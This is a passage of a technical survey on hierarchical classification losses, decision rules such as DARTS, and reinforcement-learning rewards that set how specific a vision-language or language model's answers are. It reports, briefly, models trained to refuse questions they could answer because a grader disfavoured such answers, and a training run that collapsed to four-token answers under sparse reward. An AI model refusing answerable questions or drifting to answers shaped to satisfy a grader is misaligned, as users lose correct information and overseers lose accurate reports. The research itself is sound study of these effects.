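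Chan and colleagues adapted the single-cell loss to images labeled only with leaf classes. They spread the target weight over the correct leaf and its ancestors. If each level, starting from the leaf, takes half of the remaining weight, "golden retriever" gets ½, "retriever" ¼, "dog" ⅛ and "animal" the ⅛ left over. The loss multiplies each label's weight by the negative logarithm of its node probability and adds the results, which gives 0.62 in the example.

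They trained six kinds of network on everyday objects, aircraft and birds. The hierarchical loss gave higher exact accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations, with an average gain of 4.7 points. So a hierarchical loss doesn't have to lower exact accuracy, though it did for Bertinetto and colleagues at the stronger settings.

It is less certain how much of this gain comes from the hierarchy. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every leaf the same small share of the target regardless of the tree, did nearly as well in some cases. For ResNet-50 on the birds, accuracy was 59.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, 71.5% with ordinary smoothing, 67.9% with the hierarchical loss and 73.2% with both. Used alone, the hierarchical loss did worse than ordinary smoothing for three of the six networks. The comparison also took the best of six hierarchical runs but only the best of four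 ordinary ones.

A cleaner test trained only the final layer, on top of fixed image features from an existing model, DINOv2. The hierarchical loss beat ordinary cross-entropy by 0.3 points on everyday objects, 5.1 on aircraft and 1.5 on birds.

### Letting the classifier answer with an ancestor

Most of the results so far concern which leaf a classifier predicts. If it mistakes a golden retriever for a Persian cat, a hierarchical loss might change the answer to "Labrador", which is closer but still wrong. With a decision rule that allows ancestors, the classifier might give the correct but vague answer "animal" instead. Papers on "better mistakes" usually measure the first effect, and those measurements are little evidence about the second.

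The second effect doesn't require a hierarchical loss. *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points* (Valmadre, 2022) compared classifiers that could answer at any level, using many confidence thresholds. On a collection of 10,000 species, an ordinary classifier with its leaf probabilities summed within each broader group beat classifiers that work down from the root and choose a branch at each level. This held at every threshold, including those that gave mostly general answers.

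Valmadre's explanation is that broad groups are too varied to learn as single classes. In a further test, a classifier trained on finer labels recognised broad groups better than one trained on the broad groups directly. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on the fish articles and the reduced Reuters set, probably because one example per leaf is too few to learn from. Training with a hierarchical loss can still help when there is more data, since a new one that Valmadre designed beat the ordinary classifier.

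In *A supervised ontology-aware cell annotation method for single-cell transcriptomic data*, Magre, Alshehri and colleagues improved existing cell classifiers by passing the classifiers' probabilities up the hierarchy, with no retraining.

Deng and colleagues designed an early rule of this kind, called DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search). The user sets a minimum accuracy, such as 90%, and DARTS looks for the most informative answers that meet it. It adds a constant, λ, to the information content of every label, multiplies the sum by the label's node probability, and chooses the label with the highest result:

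(information content + λ) × node probability.

At λ = 0 this is the expected information from the previous section. As λ grows, the probability of being right matters more relative to differences in information. In the dog-and-cat example, the best answer is "golden retriever" up to a λ of 0.09, "retriever" up to 1.80, "dog" up to 2.95 and "animal" beyond that. DARTS tries different values of λ on separate labelled pictures until the accuracy just meets the target.

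The same λ applies to every picture, so accuracy is guaranteed only on average. The classifier still gives specific labels to clear pictures and general ones to doubtful pictures. Deng and colleagues proved that these labels are the most informative possible at the chosen accuracy if the probabilities are right and vary smoothly from picture to picture.

Goren and colleagues compared DARTS on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers with their own threshold rule from the previous section, which climbs the tree from the most likely leaf. At a target accuracy of 90%, the two methods kept 88% and 87% of the information that naming a leaf every time would give. At 99%, DARTS kept 22% and climbing kept 40%. Climbing also missed the target by less, an average of 0.02 points compared with 0.63 for DARTS. Errors in the classifiers' probabilities may explain the difference, because the proof for DARTS assumes there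 are none.

Another advantage of climbing is that it stays on the path above the first leaf, so raising the threshold can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A rule that picks the most informative label above the threshold can jump to another branch. Compared with declining to answer, climbing reduced a combined measure of errors and lost detail across all thresholds by 15%, while the other rule reduced it by 7%.

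How the classifier was trained mattered even more. CLIP's training uses no hierarchy, yet classifiers built on CLIP improved the same measure by more than 40% over versions of the same network without that training. Better general training seems at least as promising as a special loss for producing good general answers.

### Lost detail and withheld detail

Specificity collapse would mean that a classifier gives more general answers than its uncertainty warrants. Wu and colleagues' fish classifier comes closest, because it gained broad accuracy and lost exact accuracy. But it had to name a leaf for every article, so it could not give a general answer. Its exact accuracy was 1.4%, so answering with a broad group would have been sensible if that had been allowed.

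The full Reuters set is a more worrying case because the finer distinctions could be learned from the data. On the same 200,000 texts, ordinary training reached an exact accuracy of 80%, while training with the logarithm of the win reached only 53%, with almost no difference in broad accuracy. The loss produced a classifier that had learned fewer distinctions. A user may find this just as unwelcome as a classifier that has learned the distinctions but doesn't report them, but no prompt or threshold can recover distinctions that were never learned.

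Combining soft labels with a confidence threshold could make a classifier give general answers even when its specific ones are right. Bertinetto and colleagues' classifier with β = 5 named the right leaf for 63% of the everyday pictures. But if it had learned its targets perfectly, no leaf would have had a probability above 20%, and the one-half rule would have replaced each of those correct answers with an ancestor. None of these studies tested soft labels with a threshold. Adjusting the temperature first would prevent much of this problem, since it cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 59% to 11% in Karthik and colleagues' test.

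With DARTS and climbing, the amount of detail in the answers depends on the accuracy the user asks for. If a target of 99% is stricter than the task needs, the answers will be needlessly vague. Lowering the target restores the detail without retraining, because the leaf probabilities stay the same.

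## Reinforcement learning with credit for general answers

The classifiers in the previous section choose from a fixed list of labels, but a vision–language model can write any label, which makes it difficult to add up leaf probabilities. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, where a grader gives each of the model's answers a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

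### How general the models are before training

To judge whether training made a model vague, we need to know how vague it was before. Conti and colleagues tested 13 open models with up to 8 billion parameters on ten picture collections, ranging from everyday objects to exact aircraft types. They sorted the answers into four groups: correct and specific, correct but generic, wrong but specific, and wrong and generic. They used the small language model described earlier to judge correctness. They counted an answer as specific if its meaning was close enough to that of the reference answer, with the threshold set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

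The models gave more generic answers on the collections with finer labels. On average, Idefics2 8B was the most generic. With "be generic" in the prompt, the share of correct but generic answers rose by 9.1 points, mostly replacing correct and specific ones.

These groups are only approximate. For a picture of a caprese salad, the measure of closeness gives the wrong answer "creamy sauce" a higher score than the correct answer "food". The judge accepted no model's answers for six of the nearly 1,200 labels, including the cat breeds Birman and Egyptian Mau. Some of the 13 models must have called these animals cats, so the judge probably rejected "cat" while accepting equally general answers for aircraft. Some wrong answers named another object in the picture. Depending on the model, 30% to 60% of the wrong answers matched a tag that an automatic tagger gave the same picture.

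Angheben and colleagues used a much larger judge, Llama 3 with about 70 billion parameters, and more detailed categories. In their preliminary study, almost 75% of Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers on cars and aircraft were generic. On flowers, food and pets, 39% were generic and about 40% matched the reference answer. Taking the best of 64 attempts reduced the generic share to 19% and raised matches to 74%, partly through lucky guesses.

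The model's written reasoning is better evidence that it could have given a more specific answer. In one example from Angheben and colleagues, the model wrote that the aircraft in a picture was a Boeing 737 and then answered "Aircraft". For another picture, it wrote that the fuselage was marked "Airbus A340-300" and again answered "Aircraft". This second vague answer scored better than "Airbus A340-300" would have, because the reference answer was A340-200.

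### How GRPO turns scores into training pressure

Angheben and colleagues trained this model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). It compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. The grader scores each answer.
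3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also limits how much each step can change the model and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

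Suppose a grader gives 1 for "golden retriever", 0.5 for "dog" and 0 for a wrong breed. The table shows two possible groups of ten answers to the same photograph.

| Answer | Score | Answers in group A | Advantage in group A | Answers in group B | Advantage in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 1 | 2 | +1.66 | 0 | – |
| Dog | 0.5 | 3 | +0.38 | 3 | +1.53 |
| Wrong breed | 0 | 5 | −0.90 | 7 | −0.65 |

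In group A, "dog" is reinforced slightly because its score is above the average of 0.35. In group B, no attempt names the right breed, so "dog" is the best answer and is reinforced almost as strongly as the exact match in group A. General answers are easier to get right, so they are often the best in the group when the picture is hard.

If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If only exact matches earned a reward, all ten answers in group B would score zero, so training would neither encourage nor discourage "dog" on that picture.

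### When the size of the credit stops mattering

The retreat threshold described earlier assumes that training favours the answer with the higher expected score. Dividing by the standard deviation can change this.

Suppose a model cannot tell several dog breeds apart. For each photograph of these breeds, it answers "golden retriever" in half of its attempts and "dog" in the other half. "Golden retriever" is right for 20% of the photographs, and "dog" earns 0.1 credit. Naming the breed therefore has the higher expected score, 0.20 against 0.10.

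GRPO nevertheless pushes the model towards "dog". When the breed is right, it scores 1 and "dog" scores 0.1. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1. When the breed is wrong, it scores 0 and "dog" still scores 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The gap between the scores is nine times smaller in the second case, but the push is equally strong. Since the breed is wrong four times as often as it is right, the overall push is towards "dog".

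In this two-answer case, the retreat threshold is one half for any partial credit between 0 and 1. With no credit for "dog", the threshold falls to 0, because groups in which the breed is wrong contain only zeros. With full credit, it rises to 1. Lowering the credit from 0.5 to 0.1 to discourage vague answers may therefore have very little effect. But real groups often contain more than two different scores, and then the size of the credit does matter.

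A variant called Dr.GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The threshold in the example then equals the credit, as in the original formula.

### SpeciaRL's moving bar

Angheben and colleagues designed a reward called SpeciaRL to make the model more specific without making it guess. A language model first places each answer in one of six categories by comparing it with the reference answer:

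- **Wrong:** the answer names something else, or lists several options.
- **Abstain:** the model declines to answer.
- **Generic:** the answer is true but much broader, such as "dog" for a Samoyed.
- **Less specific:** the answer is a close parent, such as "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler.
- **Specific:** the answer matches the reference answer or is a synonym.
- **More specific:** the answer names a subtype of the reference answer.

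An answer earns 1 if it is at least as informative as the best attempt in its group, and 0 otherwise. A match always earns 1, even if another attempt is more specific, and a wrong answer always earns 0. For example, "dog" earns 1 if no attempt did better, but 0 if even one attempt says "Samoyed".

The bar is meant to reflect the model's ability, but a lucky guess can also raise it. Suppose the model can't tell which of ten breeds an image shows, and a group has five random breed guesses and five answers of "dog". At least one guess will be right in 41% of such groups, and "dog" then earns zero, like a wrong breed. In the other 59%, only "dog" earns anything. Over all groups, the average advantage of "dog" is +0.44, so training still favours it. With half credit for "dog" it would be +0.75, and with credit only for exact matches it would be −0.15. By this calculation, SpeciaRL encourages general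 answers less than half credit does but, unlike an exact-match reward, doesn't encourage blind guessing.

In the main experiment, Angheben and colleagues trained Qwen2.5VL-7B on 3,000 pictures of birds, with ten attempts per picture. They then tested it on flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft to see whether what it had learned carried over to other subjects. Different language models judged the answers in training and in testing.

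The table compares SpeciaRL with the original model, a "be specific" prompt, supervised training on worked explanations of the right label, and GRPO that rewards only matches. Matches include "more specific" answers. The rest were less specific answers or abstentions.

| Model | Matches: flowers, food, pets | Generic | Wrong | Matches: cars, aircraft | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
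| Before training | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 8.1% |
| "Be specific" prompt | 51.2% | 22.4% | 16.8% | 12.8% | 45.6% | 11.0% |
| Supervised training | 66.8% | 6.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| GRPO, matches only | 56.8% | 16.2% | 21.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 10.7% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 5.1% | 14.5% |

On flowers, food and pets, SpeciaRL raised matches by almost 30 points with no increase in wrong answers. None of the training pictures showed these subjects, so the model probably already had most of this knowledge but had not been using it.

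The results on aircraft were less favourable, with generic answers falling from 81% to 2% but wrong answers rising from 7% to 21%. This is a real loss of correctness, though someone who needs to know the exact type might accept it. On cars, wrong answers fell slightly, and most of the generic answers became more specific but still incomplete, such as a car's model without its year.

The judge is given only the two labels, so it can't check whether the extra detail in a "more specific" answer is true of the picture. These answers still get as much credit as exact matches, and on flowers they rose from 0.1% before training to 13.6% with SpeciaRL.

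On new pictures of birds, SpeciaRL raised matches from 23% to 93%. The original model's best of 64 attempts reached only 59%, so the model must have learned new facts about birds as well as a new way of answering. Learning to name the right species took more examples than learning to name a species at all. With 100 training pictures instead of 3,000, generic answers on birds fell from 48% to 9%, but wrong answers rose from 11% to 34%.

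A prompt can produce some of the same changes. Angheben and colleagues tried one that told the model to give the most specific label it could and never to abstain. On cars and aircraft, its share of wrong answers rose to 16.8%, compared with 14.5% for SpeciaRL. They also scored the specificity of each answer that was not wrong, from 0.25 for an abstention to 1 for a match. The prompt raised the average score from 0.56 to 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SpeciaRL.

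### What happened when generic answers earned half credit

Angheben and colleagues also trained the model with four fixed rewards, each adding credit for one more category. These are the results on flowers, food and pets.

| Reward | Matches | Less specific | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for matches only | 56.8% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Also 0.75 for less specific | 67.5% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
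| Also 0.5 for generic | 64.7% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| Also 0.25 for abstaining | 65.3% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| SpeciaRL's moving bar | 69.0% | 5.1% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the most direct test of credit for general answers. Generic answers rose by 7.3 points, while wrong answers fell by 3.8 and matches by 2.8. If we treat these net changes as replacements, about half of the additional generic answers replaced wrong answers, and most of the rest replaced correct, more detailed ones. We would expect this pattern if the model switched to a general answer when its confidence in a more detailed one was around one half.

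The model that earned half credit for generic answers gave less than half as many of them after training as before, so the result is not evidence of specificity collapse. The published results don't include the model's confidence in the breed or species, so they can't show whether the extra generic answers were too cautious.

The other rows make it hard to attribute even the 7.3 points to the reward. When a small credit for abstaining was added, generic answers fell from 17.7% to 11.5%, almost back to their earlier level, yet none of these models abstained in the tests. The credit may have affected early training, since the original model abstained on 2% of the bird pictures, but it seems more likely that two runs with the same reward can differ by several points.

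Training with the half-credit rule gave the model almost no advantage, even when the same rule graded it on new subjects. It would earn 77.4 points per hundred pictures, compared with 76.9 for the model trained without credit for generic answers and 78.2 for SpeciaRL.

Under the matches-only reward, 16.2% of the model's answers were still generic, even though that reward gives generic answers no credit. The paper's supplement shows that these answers were concentrated in pets: 39.0% of answers on pets were generic, slightly more than before training, compared with 8.7% on food and 1.5% on flowers. The model gave no generic answers on new pictures of birds, so it had learned to be specific about birds, but this did not carry over to cats and dogs.

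The training pictures can matter as much as the reward. Angheben and colleagues kept the same reward but trained SpeciaRL on flowers or food instead of birds. The model trained on food was much more cautious on pets, where 33.7% of its answers were generic, compared with 2.8% for the model trained on flowers. It also made about half as many mistakes on pets, 8.3% compared with 16.8%.

The training method matters too. Dr.GRPO and another variant, DAPO, make the closest thing to a repeated experiment in the paper.

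| Training method | Generic, matches only | Generic, SpeciaRL | Wrong, matches only | Wrong, SpeciaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.2% | 10.7% | 21.5% | 15.2% |
| Dr.GRPO | 5.3% | 4.9% | 20.1% | 18.2% |
| DAPO | 3.2% | 4.4% | 21.0% | 17.8% |

SpeciaRL produced fewer wrong answers than the matches-only reward with all three methods. It clearly reduced generic answers with GRPO, barely changed them with Dr.GRPO and slightly increased them with DAPO. The reduction in wrong answers is therefore the safer finding. It also fits the results for the fixed rewards, where rewarding only matches produced the most wrong answers and adding half credit for generic answers produced the fewest.

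### Judge errors and runs that were not repeated

The judge's mistakes may also explain the uneven results. The two large judges, one for training and one for testing, agreed on the category of 90% of answers about flowers, food and pets and 92% of answers about cars and aircraft. A smaller judge agreed with the test judge on only 75% and 69%, respectively. Angheben and colleagues also checked 100 answers from each collection by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

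They then added random errors to the judgments, moving some answers up or down a category during training on 1,000 bird pictures. With no added errors, 7.9% of the answers on flowers, food and pets were generic. With errors in 5%, 10% and 25% of the judgments, the shares were 5.4%, 8.4% and 10.5%. Wrong answers stayed between 16% and 17%. Random errors of this size therefore seem to do little harm.

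A consistent error could have a much larger effect. If a judge always treated "dog" as a match for "Samoyed", every group would contain the same mistake, and training would reinforce it. The experiment did not test consistent errors.

Angheben and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) shows how much seeds can affect answer length. In three runs on multiple-choice questions with the same reward, one model shortened its answers from 82 tokens (words or parts of words) to at most five within 15 steps and kept them short. Another shortened its answers but later lengthened them again, and the third never shortened them. Final accuracy ranged only from 67.9% to 70.3%. Since seeds can change the length of answers this much with so little effect on accuracy, they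 might also change how general the answers are.

The same doubt applies to the comparison of group sizes. With 15 attempts per picture instead of ten, generic answers rose from 10.7% to 22.2% and wrong answers from 15.2% to 19.0%. We would expect fewer generic answers in the larger group, because a lucky guess is more likely to raise SpeciaRL's bar. Angheben and colleagues mention an earlier study in which smaller groups also worked better, but with only one run for each size, we can't tell whether the difference is real or due to chance.

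### Credit for each correct level

A reward can also sum credit for each level of the hierarchy the model gets right. This doesn't necessarily encourage general answers. The effect depends on whether the model can stop at a general label and whether a wrong label further down is penalized.

Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2025), in *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification*, trained language models to assign each patent to one of 8 sections, one of 117 classes and one of 500 subclasses. They weighted each level by the logarithm of its number of labels, which gives 0.16 for the right section, 0.36 for the right class and 0.48 for the right subclass. A model that gets the section and class right but the subclass wrong earns 0.52.

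The model cannot stop at the class because the prompt requires exactly one decision at each level, down to the subclass. Even if it could stop at the class, it would receive the same 0.52 as with a wrong subclass, so the retreat threshold is 0.

Jiang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the subclass. With Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on the subclasses of US patents was 59.9% with credit at every level and 59.7% with credit for the subclass only. Across two models, two sets of patents and three levels, accuracy under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.8 points, and it was higher with the subclass-only reward in eight of the twelve comparisons. Credit for general levels did not make the models noticeably better or vaguer.

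*TaxonRL* (von Klinski and Schall, 2026) applies the idea to pairs of bird pictures. The model names the order, family and genus of each bird, then decides whether the two belong to the same species. The reward gives a weight of 0.4 to following the required format, 0.3 to the final decision and 0.3 to the share of correct intermediate labels.

This model may sometimes stop early. If it finds that two birds belong to different families, such as a bee-eater and a kingfisher, it doesn't need to name the genus to rule out that they are the same species. When measuring the accuracy of the intermediate labels, von Klinski and Schall count such a stop as correct at the lower levels. This only applies when the general labels are enough to tell the species apart. If both birds are in the same family, the model has to continue, and a missing genus would earn no more than a wrong one.

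Giving credit for intermediate labels raised accuracy from 89.8% with ordinary GRPO to 91.7%, a difference of roughly nine pairs on a test set of about 475. On fungi, the whole improvement came from pairs of the same species, where accuracy rose from 77% to 91%. Accuracy fell slightly on every kind of pair from different species, so the model may simply have become more likely to answer "same".

The intermediate labels are also an imperfect guide to how the model reached its decision. For pairs of birds of the same species, it made the right final decision 88% of the time but got the genus right only 74% of the time. So in at least 14% of these pairs, it was right about the species despite getting the genus wrong.

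Models that work out where a photograph was taken have similar rewards. In *HoloGeo* (2026), the model predicts a country and a city, and the right country with the wrong city earns partial credit. *GeoVista* (2025) gives the least credit for the right country, more for the right state or province, and the most for the right city. Neither reward penalizes guessing a city, because a wrong city in the right country still earns the credit for the country. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds credit for coordinates close to the true location, which also encourages a precise guess.

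For GeoVista, rewarding only the correct city gave worse results than giving credit at every level, unlike in the patent experiment. The way GRPO works may explain this. If no attempt finds the right city, a city-only reward gives every answer a zero and the model learns nothing, whereas partial credit can still favour the attempts that found the right country. The patent models had already learned the subclasses through supervised training, so their groups of attempts probably contained more full matches.

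All of these rewards use general labels as steps towards a specific answer. A model trained on them is more likely to be too specific than too general, because the rewards don't encourage it to leave out uncertain details.

### Other training runs that became less informative

Clear reports of a training run drifting towards general labels are rare. The closest case from 2026 is in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, which describes models that refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the language model that graded them in training rated answers of that kind as doubtful. A panel of judges did not remove the problem when the judges shared this tendency.

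The same process could produce vague labels. If a judge accepts "dog" but often gives low scores to correct names of rare breeds, "dog" will have the higher average score even when the model can identify the breed. This specificity collapse would come from gaps in the judge's knowledge, so adding judges with the same gaps would not prevent it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. A model with 14 billion parameters was trained to fix bugs in large software projects and rewarded only for complete success. Almost every attempt failed, so in nearly every group of attempts all the rewards were zero. Within 30 training steps, the model's answers had become almost identical across attempts and had shrunk to about four tokens, though the task needed many lines of code.

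The book interprets this as the model giving up on a task it could not do. But a group in which every answer scores zero does not push the model towards short answers, so the change must have come from the few groups whose scores varied or from another part of the training. The short answers were also useless, whereas "dog" is at least true of a golden retriever.

Jiang and colleagues saw a milder change when they removed a reward for answers of a suitable length. The model gave only the three patent codes and stopped explaining its decisions, because the reward no longer depended on explanations. The codes were as specific as before, and accuracy barely changed.

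## Short factual answers and a language model's choice of detail

Vision–language models often answer "aircraft" when they could name the type. Language models that answer factual questions in text tend to make the opposite mistake of being too specific. In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. "1958" would have been a correct answer, and the agreement on the year suggests that the model had enough information to give it.

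### GRANOLA and DRAG

To measure this kind of mistake, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA, a set of 12,452 questions with reference answers at several levels of detail. They started with questions that had a single reference answer and had a language model write more general answers, using short descriptions from Wikidata. For example, the accepted answers for where Fiona Lewis was born are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. They checked 358 of the answers by hand and found that all were true, though a few were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

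GRANOLA scores accuracy and informativeness separately. An answer is accurate if it matches a reference answer at any level of detail. Its informativeness is 1 at level 1, the most specific, and exp(−λ(i − 1)) at level i, so a larger λ gives general answers less credit. Wrong answers and "I don't know" have an informativeness of 0. The accuracy score leaves out questions that the model declined to answer.

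Yona and colleagues also proposed DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), a way to improve a model's answers without retraining it. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A language model then looks for the most specific answer consistent with all the attempts. If the attempts are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, a majority vote would choose Hamburg, but DRAG answers "Germany". If the attempts have nothing useful in common, it answers "I don't know".

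With DRAG, Google's PaLM 2 models scored nearly 20 points higher in accuracy when the grader accepted general answers than when it accepted only the most specific one. Both scores are for the same answers, so the difference doesn't measure DRAG's advantage over ordinary decoding. With ordinary decoding, accepting general answers added only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave them.

The results for the medium-sized PaLM 2 model show more directly what DRAG changed. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other three.

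| Method | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct but general | Correct and most specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50% | 0% | 5% | about 45% |
| DRAG | about 36% | 7% | 20% | about 37% |

Average informativeness rose even though DRAG gave more general answers. Per hundred questions, it gained about 15 correct general answers and lost about 8 of the most specific ones. This raises average informativeness if a general answer is worth more than 8/15, or about half, as much as a specific one. Someone who needs to know the town and has little use for "England" would be worse off, unless avoiding wrong answers matters more to them than the specific answers lost.

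DRAG helped most with obscure subjects. Accuracy at the most specific level fell steeply for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views, but accuracy stayed fairly steady when a correct answer at any level of detail counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models contain some knowledge of rare subjects, but in less detail. They also point out that general answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" based only on a person's Russian-sounding name, so some of the apparent knowledge may be guesswork.

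In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) made it possible to adjust how general a model's answers are. Their method starts with the model's most common answer to a question and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the model's attempts. A language model then writes a statement that fits every answer in the set and excludes the others. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model had higher accuracy on SimpleQA than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. This doesn't show that the smaller model knew more, because the researchers had changed the grading instructions so that general answers lost no credit.

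### What a model's activations reveal about unknown names

DRAG has to compare several finished answers. Srinivas and colleagues asked whether, before it answers, a model already has the information it needs to fall back on a more general answer. They collected 4,492 examples covering eight Wikidata relations, such as where a person was born, who owns a product and what position an athlete plays.

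For each example, a language model wrote unfinished sentences with three amounts of context, the shortest being "Allan Peiper was born in". It also wrote ten general endings, such as "his hometown" or "a region in his country", and invented similar-sounding names to replace the real one. Srinivas and colleagues searched for a sample of the names in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice.

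They trained two probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The first used the activations at the end of the name to predict whether the name was real or invented. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing would score 0.5. The second used the activations just before the completion to predict whether the completion would be specific or general. It was no better than chance in the early layers but did well in the later ones.

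The activations therefore differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, but this made little difference to what the models wrote. They gave mostly specific completions even for invented names.

One possible reason is that a model begins a specific answer and then has to finish it. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by giving the models complete endings and measuring surprisal, which is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. The larger models still favoured wrong specific endings over correct general ones, and did so more strongly with longer contexts. The smaller models favoured the general endings.

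Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models may not store rare names well and therefore favour phrases made of common words. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the small models' preference has more to do with familiar wording than with caution.

The first probe also detects familiarity with a name, which is narrower than knowledge of the answer. A model may have encountered a name hundreds of times in training without learning where the person was born. The probe would then correctly classify the name as familiar, but a specific answer could still be wrong.

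All of these models belong to the Pythia family, have at most 12 billion parameters and were trained only to continue text. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, provide some evidence on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took each model's answers to 140 HotpotQA test questions and split them into separate claims. They then calculated how much detail would remain if an editor knew which claims the evidence supported and made the others more general or deleted them.

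If a general version counts as 0.6 of a specific claim, the editor would keep 90% of GPT-5.4's detail and 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. This implies that 10–25% of GPT-5.4's claims and 4–10% of Claude's were more detailed than the evidence supported. The ranges depend on how many of those claims the editor would have to delete rather than make general.

### Training a model to choose the level of detail

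Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, began with the opposite concern, that models give vaguer answers than they could. They reward a correct answer at level j with 1/√j, where level 1 is the most specific. "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

This reward favors caution more than its purpose suggests. A correct answer one level more general earns 0.71, so by the earlier formula the retreat threshold is (0.71 + 1)/2, or about 85%. But Cohen and colleagues trained most of their models on pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring one marked as better, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact size.

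After training, the informativeness of Llama 3.1 8B on GRANOLA rose from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1 to 74.8. Declining to answer earns no informativeness, so the rise in informativeness must come from more correct answers, more specific ones, or both. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2% because the model declined more often.

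These gains don't show that the original model left out detail it could have given. Some of the training questions came from GRANOLA, so the model may just have learned the kind of answer expected for those questions. In a check of 200 mistakes by trained models, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original model's in 13% of cases. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the training taught the models to treat length as a sign of detail.

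*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, published in November 2026, uses the model's consistency instead. The researchers asked each of four models when and where well-known people were born and died, sampling 20 answers to each question. The training answer was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers agreed on. If the answers disagreed about the day but agreed on 1879, the researchers trained the model to answer "1879". If no value reached 16, they trained it to answer "I don't know".

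They added a few dozen GRANOLA questions on other subjects. The training answer for each was the most specific reference answer that the model rated as more likely than 20 wrong alternatives, provided every more general one also passed this test.

The score for an answer depends on how much it narrows down the possibilities. An exact day earns 1, a year 0.54 and a century 0.18. A city earns 1, a country 0.51 and a continent 0.18. Declining earns 0 and any wrong answer −1. With these numbers, naming the day rather than the year raises the expected score only if the model is at least 77% sure of the day, assuming the year is right, which is close to the 80% agreement required in training.

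The table compares average scores, multiplied by 100. The "careful prompt" is an instruction to give a more general answer when details are uncertain. "One fixed level" means shortening every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year, chosen afterwards to give the best result on the test.

| Questions and model | Before training | Careful prompt | DRAG | One fixed level | After training |
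|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Dates, Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Dates, Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Dates, Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Places, LFM2.5 1.2B | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Places, Ministral 3 3B | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Places, Qwen3.5 9B | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
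| Places, Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

The fixed level gives the clearest evidence that the original models were too specific about dates. Removing the day and month from their answers raised accuracy from 38% to 75% for Ministral and from 50% to 83% for Gemma.

Training improved seven of the eight scores, and for the three smaller models it did at least as well as the best fixed level. A control experiment suggests that the improvement came from the agreement between samples, because LFM's scores fell slightly when the researchers trained it on reworded versions of its own single answers.

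The trained models gave more general answers mainly when the original model had been less confident. This held for all four models on three sets of questions outside the main training data, though the link was weakest on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The models had therefore learned something about when to give less detail, as well as a habit of giving less detail overall.

### Signs that the training went too far

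Answers about places lost much of their detail after training, which the average scores don't show. The next table breaks down the outcomes before and after training. Its shares of wrong and missing answers, and its average credit, follow from the published accuracy and the scores with and without the penalty for mistakes.

| Model, place questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average credit for a correct answer |
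|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% | 0.99 → 0.37 |
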